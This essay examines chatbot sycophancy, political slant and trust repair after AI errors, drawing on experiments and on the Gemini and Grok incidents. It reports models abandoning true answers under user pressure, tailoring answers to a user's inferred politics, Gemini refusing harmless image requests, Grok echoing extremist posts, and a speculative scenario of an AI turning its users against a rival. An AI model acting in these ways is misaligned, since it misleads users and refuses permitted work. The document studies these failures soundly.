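> Married men commonly served as Catholic priests for about the first thousand years, though from the fourth century church leaders in the West told them to abstain from sex. In 1139, the Second Lateran Council declared marriages by priests invalid. Eastern Catholic churches still ordain married men but don't let a man marry after he becomes a priest. [Link to a church history of the rule] Whether the celibacy rule should change depends on how you see the priesthood. Supporters say that celibacy follows Christ's example and leaves a priest free to serve everyone. Opponents say that a married man can serve just as faithfully, and that the rule turns away good candidates. Nobody knows how many more men would become priests without the rule.

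The revision cuts the opening remark about complexity because it gives the user no information. It states the history plainly because the disagreement among historians was invented. It adds the detail about the fourth century because that detail is true and relevant, and may help a user who learned that priests were always celibate see where that idea came from.

The better answer has one link because a single citation raised trust as much as five did. The link leads to a Catholic source, which this user is more likely to accept. The better answer also leaves out the claim about what most people think. Even if that claim were true, it wouldn't settle what the church should do, and it would suggest to this user that the chatbot had taken a side.

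The answer now gives each side's reasons in words that side might use. The operator can check this by asking Catholics who support the rule and Catholics who oppose it whether the answer fairly includes their view. The wording should also stay the same whoever asks, because an answer that changes with the user's politics or religion is a step towards sycophancy.

The poor answer confidently predicted that ending celibacy would solve the shortage of priests. The better one says that the effect is unknown. It expresses doubt only about this, which really is uncertain, so it doesn't need the general disclaimer.

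## When a user rejects a true answer

The Catholic user may read the careful answer about married priests and still reply, "That's wrong. Catholic priests have never had wives." The chatbot can then keep its claim and show the evidence, soften the claim, or concede.

Before doing any of these, it should check the claim again, because users who object are sometimes right. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests in which people on the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to check a post. Of the posts Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. In a smaller sample, a model from the AI search company Perplexity agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts. These people doubted posts rather than a chatbot's answers, but the figures suggest that people doubt true statements about as often as false ones.

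If the user turns out to be right, the chatbot should change its answer, and doing so isn't sycophancy. The case is harder when the chatbot's original answer is correct.

### Accuracy and approval under pressure

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of the AI model GPT-5.4-mini. They told the "objective" version to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. They told the "soft" version to acknowledge the user's view first and disagree only very gently, and the "hard" version to agree even if that made its answers less accurate. The default version had no such instructions.

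All four did about equally well on ordinary test questions. The researchers then had a simulated user challenge the model's answers repeatedly in favour of wrong ones. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policies, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the versions. They rated how respectful and satisfying it was on five-point scales:

| Version | Correct after repeated challenges | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
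|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People also trusted the objective version less than the default one (3.73 against 4.26), a gap equal to about 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

Users might react more or less negatively to a chatbot that defends a fact than they did in this study. Whether to ban single-use plastics is partly a question of values, so a chatbot that argues about it may just seem opinionated. Naveed and Fain changed both the chatbot's tone and its willingness to disagree, so they can't tell which change people disliked.

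### Keep the claim and show the evidence

In the slant model, a chatbot that only repeats its answer gives the user no new information, since a slanted source would do the same. Evidence that the user can check is more useful. The user who began 95% sure that priests never had wives is 72% sure after the chatbot's answer, and puts the chance of slant at 52%. Suppose this user then opens a church document that describes married priests, and thinks such a description is nine times as likely if married priests existed as if they did not. The user's confidence that priests never had wives then falls to 22%, and the suspicion of slant falls to 25%.

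For a user who began 99% sure, the same document would lower confidence in the belief from 93% to 60% and suspicion from 63% to 45%. A user who was completely certain would dismiss the document too. For everyone else, good evidence both corrects the belief and restores trust, as long as they trust the evidence more than the chatbot. Grok often doesn't provide evidence that users can check. In Wack and Warren's data, only 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to unnamed reports or searches.

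A reply to the Catholic user might be:

> I checked again, and married men did commonly serve as Catholic priests for about the first thousand years of the Church. The First Letter to Timothy says a bishop should be the husband of one wife. The ideal of celibacy is also very old, which may be why you learned that priests never had wives. [Link to a church history of the rule] If you have a source that says otherwise, I can look at it.

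The reply concedes only what is true and cites a text the user probably owns. Costello and colleagues' dialogues with conspiracy believers also worked mainly through evidence. But a chatbot probably shouldn't argue for long, because people in Little and Nunnari's experiment became more partisan when they had to argue a side. It can make its case once, answer any new objection, and then help with whatever the user asks next.

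### Soften the tone, not the claim

A chatbot could instead reply that the history is complicated and that views differ. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) points out that a model that retreats into uncertainty has still abandoned a correct judgment, even though it hasn't adopted the user's false belief. Models may do this because contradicting people directly can embarrass them, and expressing uncertainty makes the disagreement milder.

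In Naveed and Fain's tests, the version told to disagree gently was less accurate under pressure than the default one and no more popular. An operator who gives a chatbot this instruction may therefore cause it to stop disagreeing.

In principle, a chatbot could be friendly to the user without distorting the facts. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that validation made people enjoy sycophantic chatbots, while one-sided facts made their attitudes more extreme.

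The friendliness may not make the facts easier to accept. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found little evidence that flattery and validation help people accept critical information. A warm tone might keep the Catholic user in the conversation without making the history more believable.

### Give way

Giving in is the worst choice for accuracy. Models already give in too readily. *Not One Belief* (2026) reviews experiments in which just asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and become less accurate.

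When an AI agrees with users who are wrong, it makes it harder for them to discover their mistakes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to work out the rule behind some numbers. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it, nearly five times the share among those who used an ordinary GPT chatbot. The ordinary chatbot behaved much like one instructed to confirm the user's guess. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into a false belief, because each validation makes the user more confident and leads to a bolder claim.

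Chatbots that abandon a true answer when a user rejects it often apologize as well ("I'm sorry for the mistake, you're right"). Apologies can be useful after real errors, but a chatbot that apologizes for a true answer is falsely claiming that it made a mistake.

Apologizing for a true answer and withdrawing it could also backfire. If the user already suspected the chatbot of inventing things about the church, the apology would seem to confirm it and give them a reason to doubt its other true answers on the subject. If they later read the church's history, they would learn that the chatbot had dropped a true statement to please them. The chatbot can still apologize for a real mistake, such as a confusing sentence.

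### Whether agreement earns trust

Users may still like an AI that gives way. For the live experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. People rated the sycophantic version's answers 9% higher in quality than the non-sycophantic version's. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, though it left them more convinced they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

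Rathje and colleagues found a similar preference on politics, in three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants saw the chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as highly biased. So when operators measure slant by asking users, some of the bias users report is just disagreement. Yet the chatbots that challenged people made their attitudes less extreme and less certain, so people were learning something from a source they thought biased.

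Conlon and Schwardmann found evidence to the contrary. They had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest or how much to give away, some with an ordinary chatbot and some with one told to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again, although the evidence for the last effect was weak (p < 0.10).

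These findings are consistent once we account for the levels of agreeableness each team compared. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was already sycophantic, and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot about that agreeable, which is typical of commercial models, with a less agreeable one. Approval seems to rise as a chatbot goes from independent to ordinarily agreeable, then level off or fall as it becomes more agreeable still. Naveed and Fain's ratings follow the same pattern.

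An operator who makes an ordinary chatbot firmer should therefore expect to lose some approval, and probably some users. We don't know how many users, because Cheng and colleagues asked people about their intentions, and Conlon and Schwardmann asked about the next decision in the same experiment. Neither study measured whether people came back a week later. An honest operator can treat the loss as a reason to work on tone and sources.

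### Answers that shift with the user's politics

A chatbot can also change its answer to suit the user before the user has objected to anything. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put survey questions to six models from 2024 and 2025 and changed only what the person asking said about themselves. On the 500 questions that most divided Americans, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time. This share fell to 14–43% when the person claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

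The study's main measure compares the models' answers with the spread of answers in each party. On this measure, the conservative cue moved the models eight times as far as the progressive one. The models started on the left and had little room to move further that way, so this difference doesn't mean that they accommodate conservatives eight times as much. As a share of the room available, the two shifts in the percentages above are broadly similar. Törnberg and Schimmel also note that the models that initially leaned furthest left shifted the most to the right.

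Most of those questions asked for opinions. Facts seem to hold up better, according to Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, who ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. The scripted user revealed a political identity in small talk, asked a question, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion the systems behaved very differently:

- GPT-5.5 moved towards whatever view the user held.
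- Google's Gemma refused to take a side with anyone.
- Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, but didn't move towards their view.
- Grok 4.3 moved towards conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave every user the same firm answer. Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. All six agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so they can accommodate people but mostly don't on settled questions. Operators can't assume this will last, because Timoneda also found that Grok had changed between versions, from accommodating both sides on abortion to accommodating only conservatives.

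People rarely tell a chatbot their party, so the effect in ordinary use could be much smaller. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reports an audit it ran just before the 2026 midterms. The researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races send election questions from their own accounts, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer's slant without knowing whether memory was on.

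In a preliminary analysis, memory moved the answers slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant came from what the answers emphasized, and a user would have almost no chance of noticing it. Small differences in emphasis could still add up across many conversations, though the audit covered only a few days.

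### Leaving for a friendlier chatbot

A user who can't get one chatbot to agree can try another. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied about 1.67 million fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

The choice of bot can affect the answer. When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 53% of the time, and in 14% of cases one called the post true and the other called it false. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew that Grok had written them. Knowing that Perplexity had written a fact-check had no such effect.

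None of this shows that people went to Grok because another chatbot had told them an unwelcome truth. They may have used it because it was available on X or because they like its owner, Elon Musk. Grok's ratings did not reliably favor Republicans either, since both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

An experiment gives better evidence that politics affects which AI system people choose. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a companion study in which 1,884 Americans saw answers from four AI systems and then chose one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers. Seventy-one percent returned to a model they had preferred earlier.

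### Groups locked in to rival AIs

The researcher Ozzie Gooen imagines where this could end, in a story labelled as speculative fiction. By 2028, Trump's supporters, the far left and the political centre each have their own AI. A fourth AI is more accurate, but it is slow, expensive and widely disliked, and a rival AI becomes very good at making its own users distrust the fourth. The AIs then compete for people who haven't yet committed to one. Eventually most people, especially those with money, rely permanently on one AI and let it manage their resources.

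The requests on X and the experiment on choosing a model give some support to the first step, in which political groups choose different AIs. In both, though, the groups' choices overlapped a good deal.

Laboratory evidence suggests that AIs could then drift towards their users' views. Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from one that was 90% Republican. The two models in each pair then gave different answers to 12% to 41% of new political questions, depending on the model. Real audiences are much less lopsided, and the drift is preventable. In a test on a smaller model, the share of questions the two copies answered differently fell from 32% to 4% when both learned from the same mixed audience.

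AI products with different political slants already exist, whatever the cause. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a model from Grok's developer. Grokipedia's biographies of nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of Democrats, read as if their author were more conservative than Wikipedia's.

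For the process to reinforce itself, users would also have to notice that the models had drifted and choose between them on that basis. Törnberg and colleagues simulated this with 5,000 artificial users and found that small initial differences could grow, but only if users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. They haven't tested it with people. The later steps of Gooen's story, in which an AI turns its users against a more accurate rival and people never leave, are conjecture. The fact that people go back to a model within one experiment doesn't show that they would stay with it for life.

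Some evidence points against the scenario. beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* quotes a *Financial Times* analysis that found every chatbot it covered nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok did so from the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek from the centre-left. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the ordinary, mildly sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposing leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected AI advice to push people apart.

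So rival AIs could have users with different politics and still pull them all towards the middle. That would change if developers started training each AI mainly on its own users' approval, which they can decide not to do.

### Letting users choose a viewpoint

A developer might keep people with different politics on one chatbot by letting them choose its viewpoint openly. Hall argues for this in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*. US guidance on the neutrality rule for federal purchases exempts partisan judgments that the user asks for or can readily see. Hall worries that companies will use the exemption to quietly tailor answers to what they guess each user wants to hear.

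In Hall's prototype, the user first gets a neutral answer and can then choose to see the question from a labelled viewpoint, such as a libertarian one. Other designs would show two viewpoints side by side, or have users pick one before they start.

The main advantage of a declared viewpoint is that users would know about the slant, which ChatGPT users in the Princeton audit had little chance of spotting. The chatbot would also have less reason to guess users' politics, and guessing tends to lead to agreeing with them. People who suspect a chatbot of hiding its politics might find a declared viewpoint easier to tolerate, although nobody seems to have tested this.

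Hall acknowledges that many users may never open the menu, and that those who do may pick their own side and stay there. A company that writes its opponents' viewpoint may also caricature it, so Hall suggests bringing in political groups to help or letting outsiders publish their own viewpoints. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which makes a chatbot.

Labels may also do less than Hall hopes. When Ibrahim and colleagues warned people about a chatbot's sycophancy, people trusted it less, but the warnings didn't detectably reduce its influence on them. Someone who chooses a conservative or progressive viewpoint for a chatbot may forget that choice within a few months and take the chatbot's answers as neutral.

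The idea also makes sense only for questions of value. If a "traditional Catholic" setting could change the answer about the first thousand years, choosing it would just be a slower way to make the chatbot abandon a true answer. The setting could reasonably put the case for celibacy first, draw on Catholic writers and explain the rule as its defenders do, but it would have to leave the sentence about married priests unchanged.

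## Repairing trust after a real error

Sometimes the user who objects is right. Suppose the chatbot tells the Catholic user that the church first required priests to be celibate in the 1560s. The user knows the rule is centuries older and says so. The chatbot has to correct itself, and it could also apologize, explain how the error happened or promise to do better.

Most research on these options is about people and robots. It supports admitting ordinary mistakes, but it also finds that people accused of dishonesty often regain more trust by denying it than by admitting it, which is awkward for anyone who wants an AI to be honest.

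### The accountant who apologized or denied

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed 200 students a filmed job interview with a tax accountant. The recruiter says that people at the applicant's old firm blame the applicant for a tax return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that the applicant hadn't known the tax rules well enough (a competence violation), and others heard that the applicant had done it on purpose (an integrity violation). The applicant then either apologized and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

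Students generally trusted an applicant accused of ignorance more after an apology than after a denial, but the reverse was true when the accusation was cheating. The pattern was strongest in their ratings of the applicant's integrity, but it also appeared in whether they would hire the applicant and how much responsibility they would give them.

Kim and colleagues argue that an apology lowers trust by confirming guilt and raises it by suggesting that the person will do better. People know that competent workers make mistakes, so admitting one does little harm. But they treat an admission of cheating as strong evidence of bad character, as Reeder and Brewer's theory predicts, and later good behaviour does little to offset it.

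The slant model gives a similar result. After one falsehood about priests, the user in the earlier example thought there was a 67% chance that the chatbot was slanted. An apology for slanting the answer would raise this to 100%. A denial would lower it a little if slanted sources sometimes confess. For example, if slanted sources deny slanting 70% of the time and honest sources always deny it, the estimate falls to 58%.

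In a second experiment, 444 students also read that the state accounting board had investigated and found the applicant guilty or innocent. The students trusted guilty applicants more if they had apologized and innocent ones more if they had denied the accusation, which is another reason for a chatbot not to apologize for a true answer. Surprisingly, though, guilty applicants who had lied about deliberate cheating ended up hardly worse off on most measures than those who had admitted it from the start.

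Apologies and denials each restored some of the students' trust, but it generally remained lower than before the accusation.

### What an honest AI can deny

Fuoli et al. found that a company accused of corruption seemed to have more integrity if it denied the accusation than if it apologized, even when the evidence against it was strong. A developer who cared only about trust might therefore have its chatbot deny every accusation of bias. An honest AI can't deny a real error, so it may lose more trust than a dishonest one.

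A chatbot often can't honestly deny an error either, even when the denial would be true, because a language model has no reliable record of why it produced a particular sentence. If it tells the Catholic user that it has no bias against the church, that claim is a guess.

The operator can find out more by reading the chatbot's instructions, checking the sources it used, and testing it on similar questions about other religions. If the operator finds no sign of slant, it can admit the error and deny bias: "The date was wrong. We have since tested 300 questions about several religions, and the chatbot was no less accurate about the Catholic Church." This would treat the error as a competence violation because the evidence supports that, not because it sounds better. Kim and colleagues didn't test this combination, though their results for innocent applicants suggest that a true denial helps.

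If the tests do find slant, the operator should say so. It will probably lose some trust by admitting it, at least at first.

Saying nothing is also a poor choice. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) tested reticence, or declining to comment, in two laboratory experiments with participants from two countries. They argue that reticence combines the main weaknesses of apology and denial. Like an apology, it doesn't clear the person of guilt, and like a denial, it gives no sign that the person will improve. A chatbot that changes the subject when corrected would have the same problem.

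### A robot that broke its promise

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don’t Believe You*, tested apology and denial by having 82 people each play a shooting game against a small humanoid robot in the same room. The robot promised not to use a power that would freeze the player's spaceship, then used it. In half the games it exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, and in the other half it celebrated. When the round ended, it either apologized or denied having pushed the button.

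In the next round, players got the chance to freeze the robot in return. The shares who took it were:

| The robot's reaction | The robot apologized | The robot denied it |
|---|---|---|
| "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" | 14% | 29% |
| "Yes! You're immobilized!" | 30% | 60% |

Retaliation was most common when the robot celebrated and then denied it, although Kim and colleagues had found denial to be the better response to an integrity violation. Trust ratings after the game were closer to their finding. After the supposed mistake, trust was higher with an apology than with a denial (3.54 against 2.73 out of 7). After the celebration, it was slightly higher with a denial, but that difference could be due to chance.

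The denial in the game was also much less believable than the accountant's, because the players had just heard the robot celebrate, while the students could not know what had happened at the accountant's old firm. A chatbot user with the false answer still on the screen is in the same position as the players. But each group had only about 20 people, and the difference between the mistake and the celebration had disappeared by the players' second chance to retaliate. Sebo and colleagues advise caution about any repair that relies on deception.

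### The right moment to apologize

An apology can come right after the error or when the user next has to decide whether to rely on the machine. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, compared these two timings with 319 people in a simulated office. A robot guided each person to a meeting room, usually by a pointlessly long route. Then a fire alarm went off, and the person had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow the robot or leave another way, such as through a marked exit.

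When a robot had earlier led people directly to a meeting room, 71% followed it in an emergency. When it had taken a long route and not apologized, 24% did. An apology or a promise to do better made no significant difference if the robot gave it on arrival at the meeting room, but the same messages during the emergency raised the share who followed to about the level for a robot that had made no mistake.

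The evidence on timing is stronger for promises than for apologies, because the difference between an early and a late apology could be due to chance. Robinette and colleagues also excluded people who couldn't remember what the robot had told them. The late messages might therefore be less effective in an ordinary crowd, where some people wouldn't notice them.

One late message worked just as well without mentioning the mistake. The robot displayed "This exit is closer", although its exit was about as far away as the marked one, and people followed without checking. A repair can restore trust while giving people a bad reason for it.

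This suggests that a chatbot should correct an error immediately, so the user isn't left with a false belief, and mention it again when the user returns to the subject. Nobody seems to have tested this with a chatbot.

### The third mistake

Most of these experiments involve a single failure, and repairs seem to work less well after several. In an experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, described in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), 240 people worked with a robot that sometimes made mistakes. It responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After three mistakes, none of these responses had fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy.

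Esterwood and Robert's earlier *Do You Still Trust Me?* (2021) describes a similar task with 164 people. A virtual robot picked up ten boxes in a factory, three of them wrong, and used the same kind of message after each mistake. People who heard explanations gave it the highest ratings for integrity, and those who heard promises gave it the highest for benevolence. The messages made no significant difference to its perceived ability, presumably because it kept picking up the wrong boxes.

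The "explanation" in this experiment was only "I see, that was the wrong serial number", which acknowledges the error without explaining it. The robot promised to do better next time and then broke that promise twice, so it's odd that promises did as well as they did. Esterwood and Robert measured trustworthiness only at the end, so these preliminary results can't show how much trust any message restored.

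Schweitzer and colleagues' *Promises and Lies* (2006) found that, in a game played for money, a promise to behave better sped up the recovery of trust after a partner had acted selfishly. But if the partner had also deceived people, trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and a run of good behaviour. An operator caught in a false denial may face the same difficulty.

### Alice and the careers advice

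Chatbots often apologize, but few experiments have examined which apologies people like. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people three conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, the chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking. In another, it cited an article that didn't exist. In the third, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching after Alice said she liked problem solving and teamwork, and she asked whether it would have suggested the same to a boy.

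The chatbot always corrected the error, and participants chose between pairs of apologies. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry". An explanatory one added a cause, such as a mix-up over time zones, and an empathic one described how the error might affect Alice.

| Error | Most preferred apology | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory | Empathic came second and rote last |
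| Invented article | No clear preference | None of the differences was significant |
| Gender bias | Empathic | Explanatory did no better than rote |

After giving the biased advice, the chatbot attributed its assumption to stereotypes in its training data, which some participants took as an excuse. The empathic version acknowledged that biased advice can unfairly limit people's choices, but some participants found it too placating.

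Participants also described how they would react to each error, and their comments on the biased advice were sharply divided. About 19% called it a major error and 40% called it minor, compared with 9% and 18% for the wrong booking time. One participant thought Alice was being too sensitive, while another saw blatant sexism and would have trusted the chatbot much less.

A standard apology for bias will therefore seem excessive to some users and inadequate to others. On average, ratings of anger and of unwillingness to use the chatbot again did not differ significantly between the three errors. But people were less willing to trust its next answer after the biased advice or the invented article than after the wrong time.

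The main weakness is that participants judged Alice's conversation rather than their own. A man who finds Alice oversensitive might react differently when a chatbot insults his religion. Ashktorab and colleagues also asked which apology people preferred, not whether they trusted the chatbot more after hearing it. Their results can guide the wording of an apology but can't show that apologizing restores trust.

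### Chatbots that correct themselves

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat directly with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and their favourite food. Partway through, Drew stated a common health myth as fact, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After some more small talk, one group got a correction from Drew, one from a web page, and one from a different chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

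| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness (1–7) | Drew's expertise (1–7) | Fall in belief in the myth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections changed people's beliefs by about the same amount, but people trusted Drew more when it corrected itself. Several participants took the correction as a sign of honesty. One participant in the Dr. Kerry group, however, treated a mistake about nutrition or sleep as an integrity violation, deciding that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie to me".

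Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damage to a chatbot's credibility. Their experiment doesn't establish that, because all three groups saw an error and they didn't measure trust beforehand. All three groups may have lost trust in Drew, and simply lost less when it corrected itself. The topics were also unlikely to offend anyone, and Drew corrected itself unprompted, whereas in ordinary use the person often notices the error first.

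Still, the result suggests that an operator that finds an error in its logs would protect more trust by having the same chatbot correct it in the same conversation than by posting a correction on its website. Few of the affected users would see a correction posted there.

### Repair when trust is already low

A user who distrusted the chatbot before the error may respond differently to a repair. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) notes that researchers have rarely studied how people's experience, ability and motivation affect whether a repair works. Nobody seems to have tested a repair on people who distrusted the AI before it made a political or religious error.

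The closest study involves a hospital robot and only 16 people. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, asked them to choose, 60 times over, between letting a robot deliver medicine alone and steering it themselves. The robot failed a quarter of its solo deliveries and gave one of four kinds of message after each failure. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which a person's trust is either high or low at any moment:

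| Event | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, then a denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, then a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then a long explanation of the cause and the fix | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then an apology and a promise | 67% | 4% |
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |

Denial was best at keeping trust high, but it never raised trust that was already low. If the same is true of chatbots, an operator that chose its messages by testing them on satisfied users could pick a message that does nothing for distrustful users. The long explanation did better when trust was low, perhaps because it included a repair, such as a cleaned camera lens. With so few people, the exact percentages are very uncertain.

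A successful delivery was about twice as likely to raise low trust as the best message after a failure. But people with low trust sent the robot out alone only about half the time, and in the model their trust never recovered after they steered the robot themselves. Similarly, a chatbot user who stops asking about the church never sees the chatbot answer those questions correctly.

*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how trust recovered over a longer period. In a firefighting game, a robot teammate refused to come when called. It told half of the 38 players only that it was busy, and the others that it first had to help someone leave the building. Trust fell at once from about 8 out of 10 to between 4 and 5 in both groups. By the end of the game, trust was back to 7.9 among players who had heard the reason, while the others had regained only about half of the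 trust they had lost.

An explanation may therefore seem useless in a survey taken right after an error but still help later. However, saving someone from a fire is an unusually good excuse, and the robot soon came back to help in both versions. Players with more negative attitudes to robots reported lower trust after the game, although these attitudes were not linked to trust before it. Webb and colleagues suggest that such people find it harder to recover trust. This is plausible, but the study was too small to test whether the explanation helped them less.

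### Google's Gemini images

When an error becomes a public scandal, both the chatbot and the company usually have to respond. In February 2024, users discovered that Google's Gemini drew historical figures with an implausible mix of races and sexes. It drew some German soldiers of the 1940s as people of colour, and could produce a woman in papal robes when asked for a pope. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Many conservatives attributed this to a political agenda rather than a malfunction.

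Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, admitted in a blog post that the feature had made mistakes and gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range made no sense, and the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. He wrote that Google hadn't intended either result. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff that some responses had shown bias and that this was unacceptable.

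Raghavan's statement about Gemini's images roughly combined admitting the error with denying the motive. It named a specific cause, and Google had withdrawn the feature as well as apologizing. Raghavan promised that Google would act when it found problems, but he declined to promise that Gemini would never produce offensive images again.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was less careful, saying that the feature should return within a few weeks. It came back about six months later with a newer image model, at first only for paying users. Google described extra testing but doesn't seem to have published results for the kinds of request that had gone wrong. Those results would have let outsiders check the repair.

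There seem to be no surveys of the same people before the scandal, just after it and again after the repair, so nobody can say whether trust returned. Google reported more than 400 million monthly Gemini users by May 2025, but most of them may never have been offended. The near-neutral ratings that Google's models received in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall don't show whether trust returned either, because the raters didn't know which company had made each model.

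### Grok's antisemitic posts

The case of xAI's Grok is closer to a repeated violation. In May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions and said it would publish those instructions, review changes more carefully and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. The company deleted posts and, a few days later, apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior". It said that a code update, live for 16 hours, had made Grok echo the views in users' posts, including extremist ones. It quoted some of the instructions responsible, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The company said it had removed the old code and would publish Grok's new instructions.

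This explanation was more detailed than many corporate apologies, and publishing the instructions gave outsiders something to inspect. But the company blamed code and stressed that the underlying model was not at fault, while the instructions reflected choices about what Grok should be like. The company had also recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could support, a line it removed after the posts. Readers could reasonably see the episode as a choice rather than an accident, and in the experiment by Kox and colleagues, people who heard that a guide had made a deliberate choice thought less of its goodwill.

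No published survey seems to have tracked whether Grok's users, or Jewish users in particular, regained their trust. People kept using Grok to check facts on X, but that doesn't show that trust came back, because the people who stayed may not be the people who felt threatened. The US Defense Department also announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million within a week of the posts, but the contract was probably under discussion before them.

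### A procedure for real errors

An operator can put these findings together in six steps, though the evidence for some is thin:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Verify the disputed claim before agreeing or apologizing | Partly tested. Kim and colleagues found that a response that later evidence contradicted lowered trust. |
| 2. Correct the error in the same conversation, with a source | Self-correction has support from Sen and Lee, on health myths only. Adding a source the user already trusts is inference. |
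| 3. Name the cause, if known | Ashktorab and colleagues found that people preferred this for a factual error but not for bias. Webb and colleagues found that a reason helped trust recover. |
| 4. Show what has changed | Tested on robots, with very few people, by Mangalindan and colleagues. For chatbots it is inference. |
| 5. Promise only what the operator can deliver | Promises can speed up recovery, as *Promises and Lies* reports. That broken ones would do extra harm with a chatbot is inference. |
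| 6. Mention the correction when the user next asks about the subject | Robinette and colleagues found that late messages worked better for a robot. For chatbots it is inference. |

After checking the date of the celibacy rule, the chatbot might reply:

> You're right, and I'm sorry for the mistake. The rule is much older than the 1560s. The Second Lateran Council declared priests' marriages invalid in 1139, and the Council of Trent upheld the rule in 1563. [Link to the texts of both councils] I don't know what caused the error. I can check the other dates I gave you.

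The apology is short because the user has only pointed out a wrong date. If the user had objected that the answer insulted the church, the chatbot could have added one sentence acknowledging why the date matters. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve components of a full apology, including accepting responsibility, explaining, repairing the harm, expressing regret and asking for forgiveness. A chatbot can do the first three without claiming to have feelings. "I'm sorry" is an ordinary courtesy, but a chatbot that says it feels terrible may be making another false statement.

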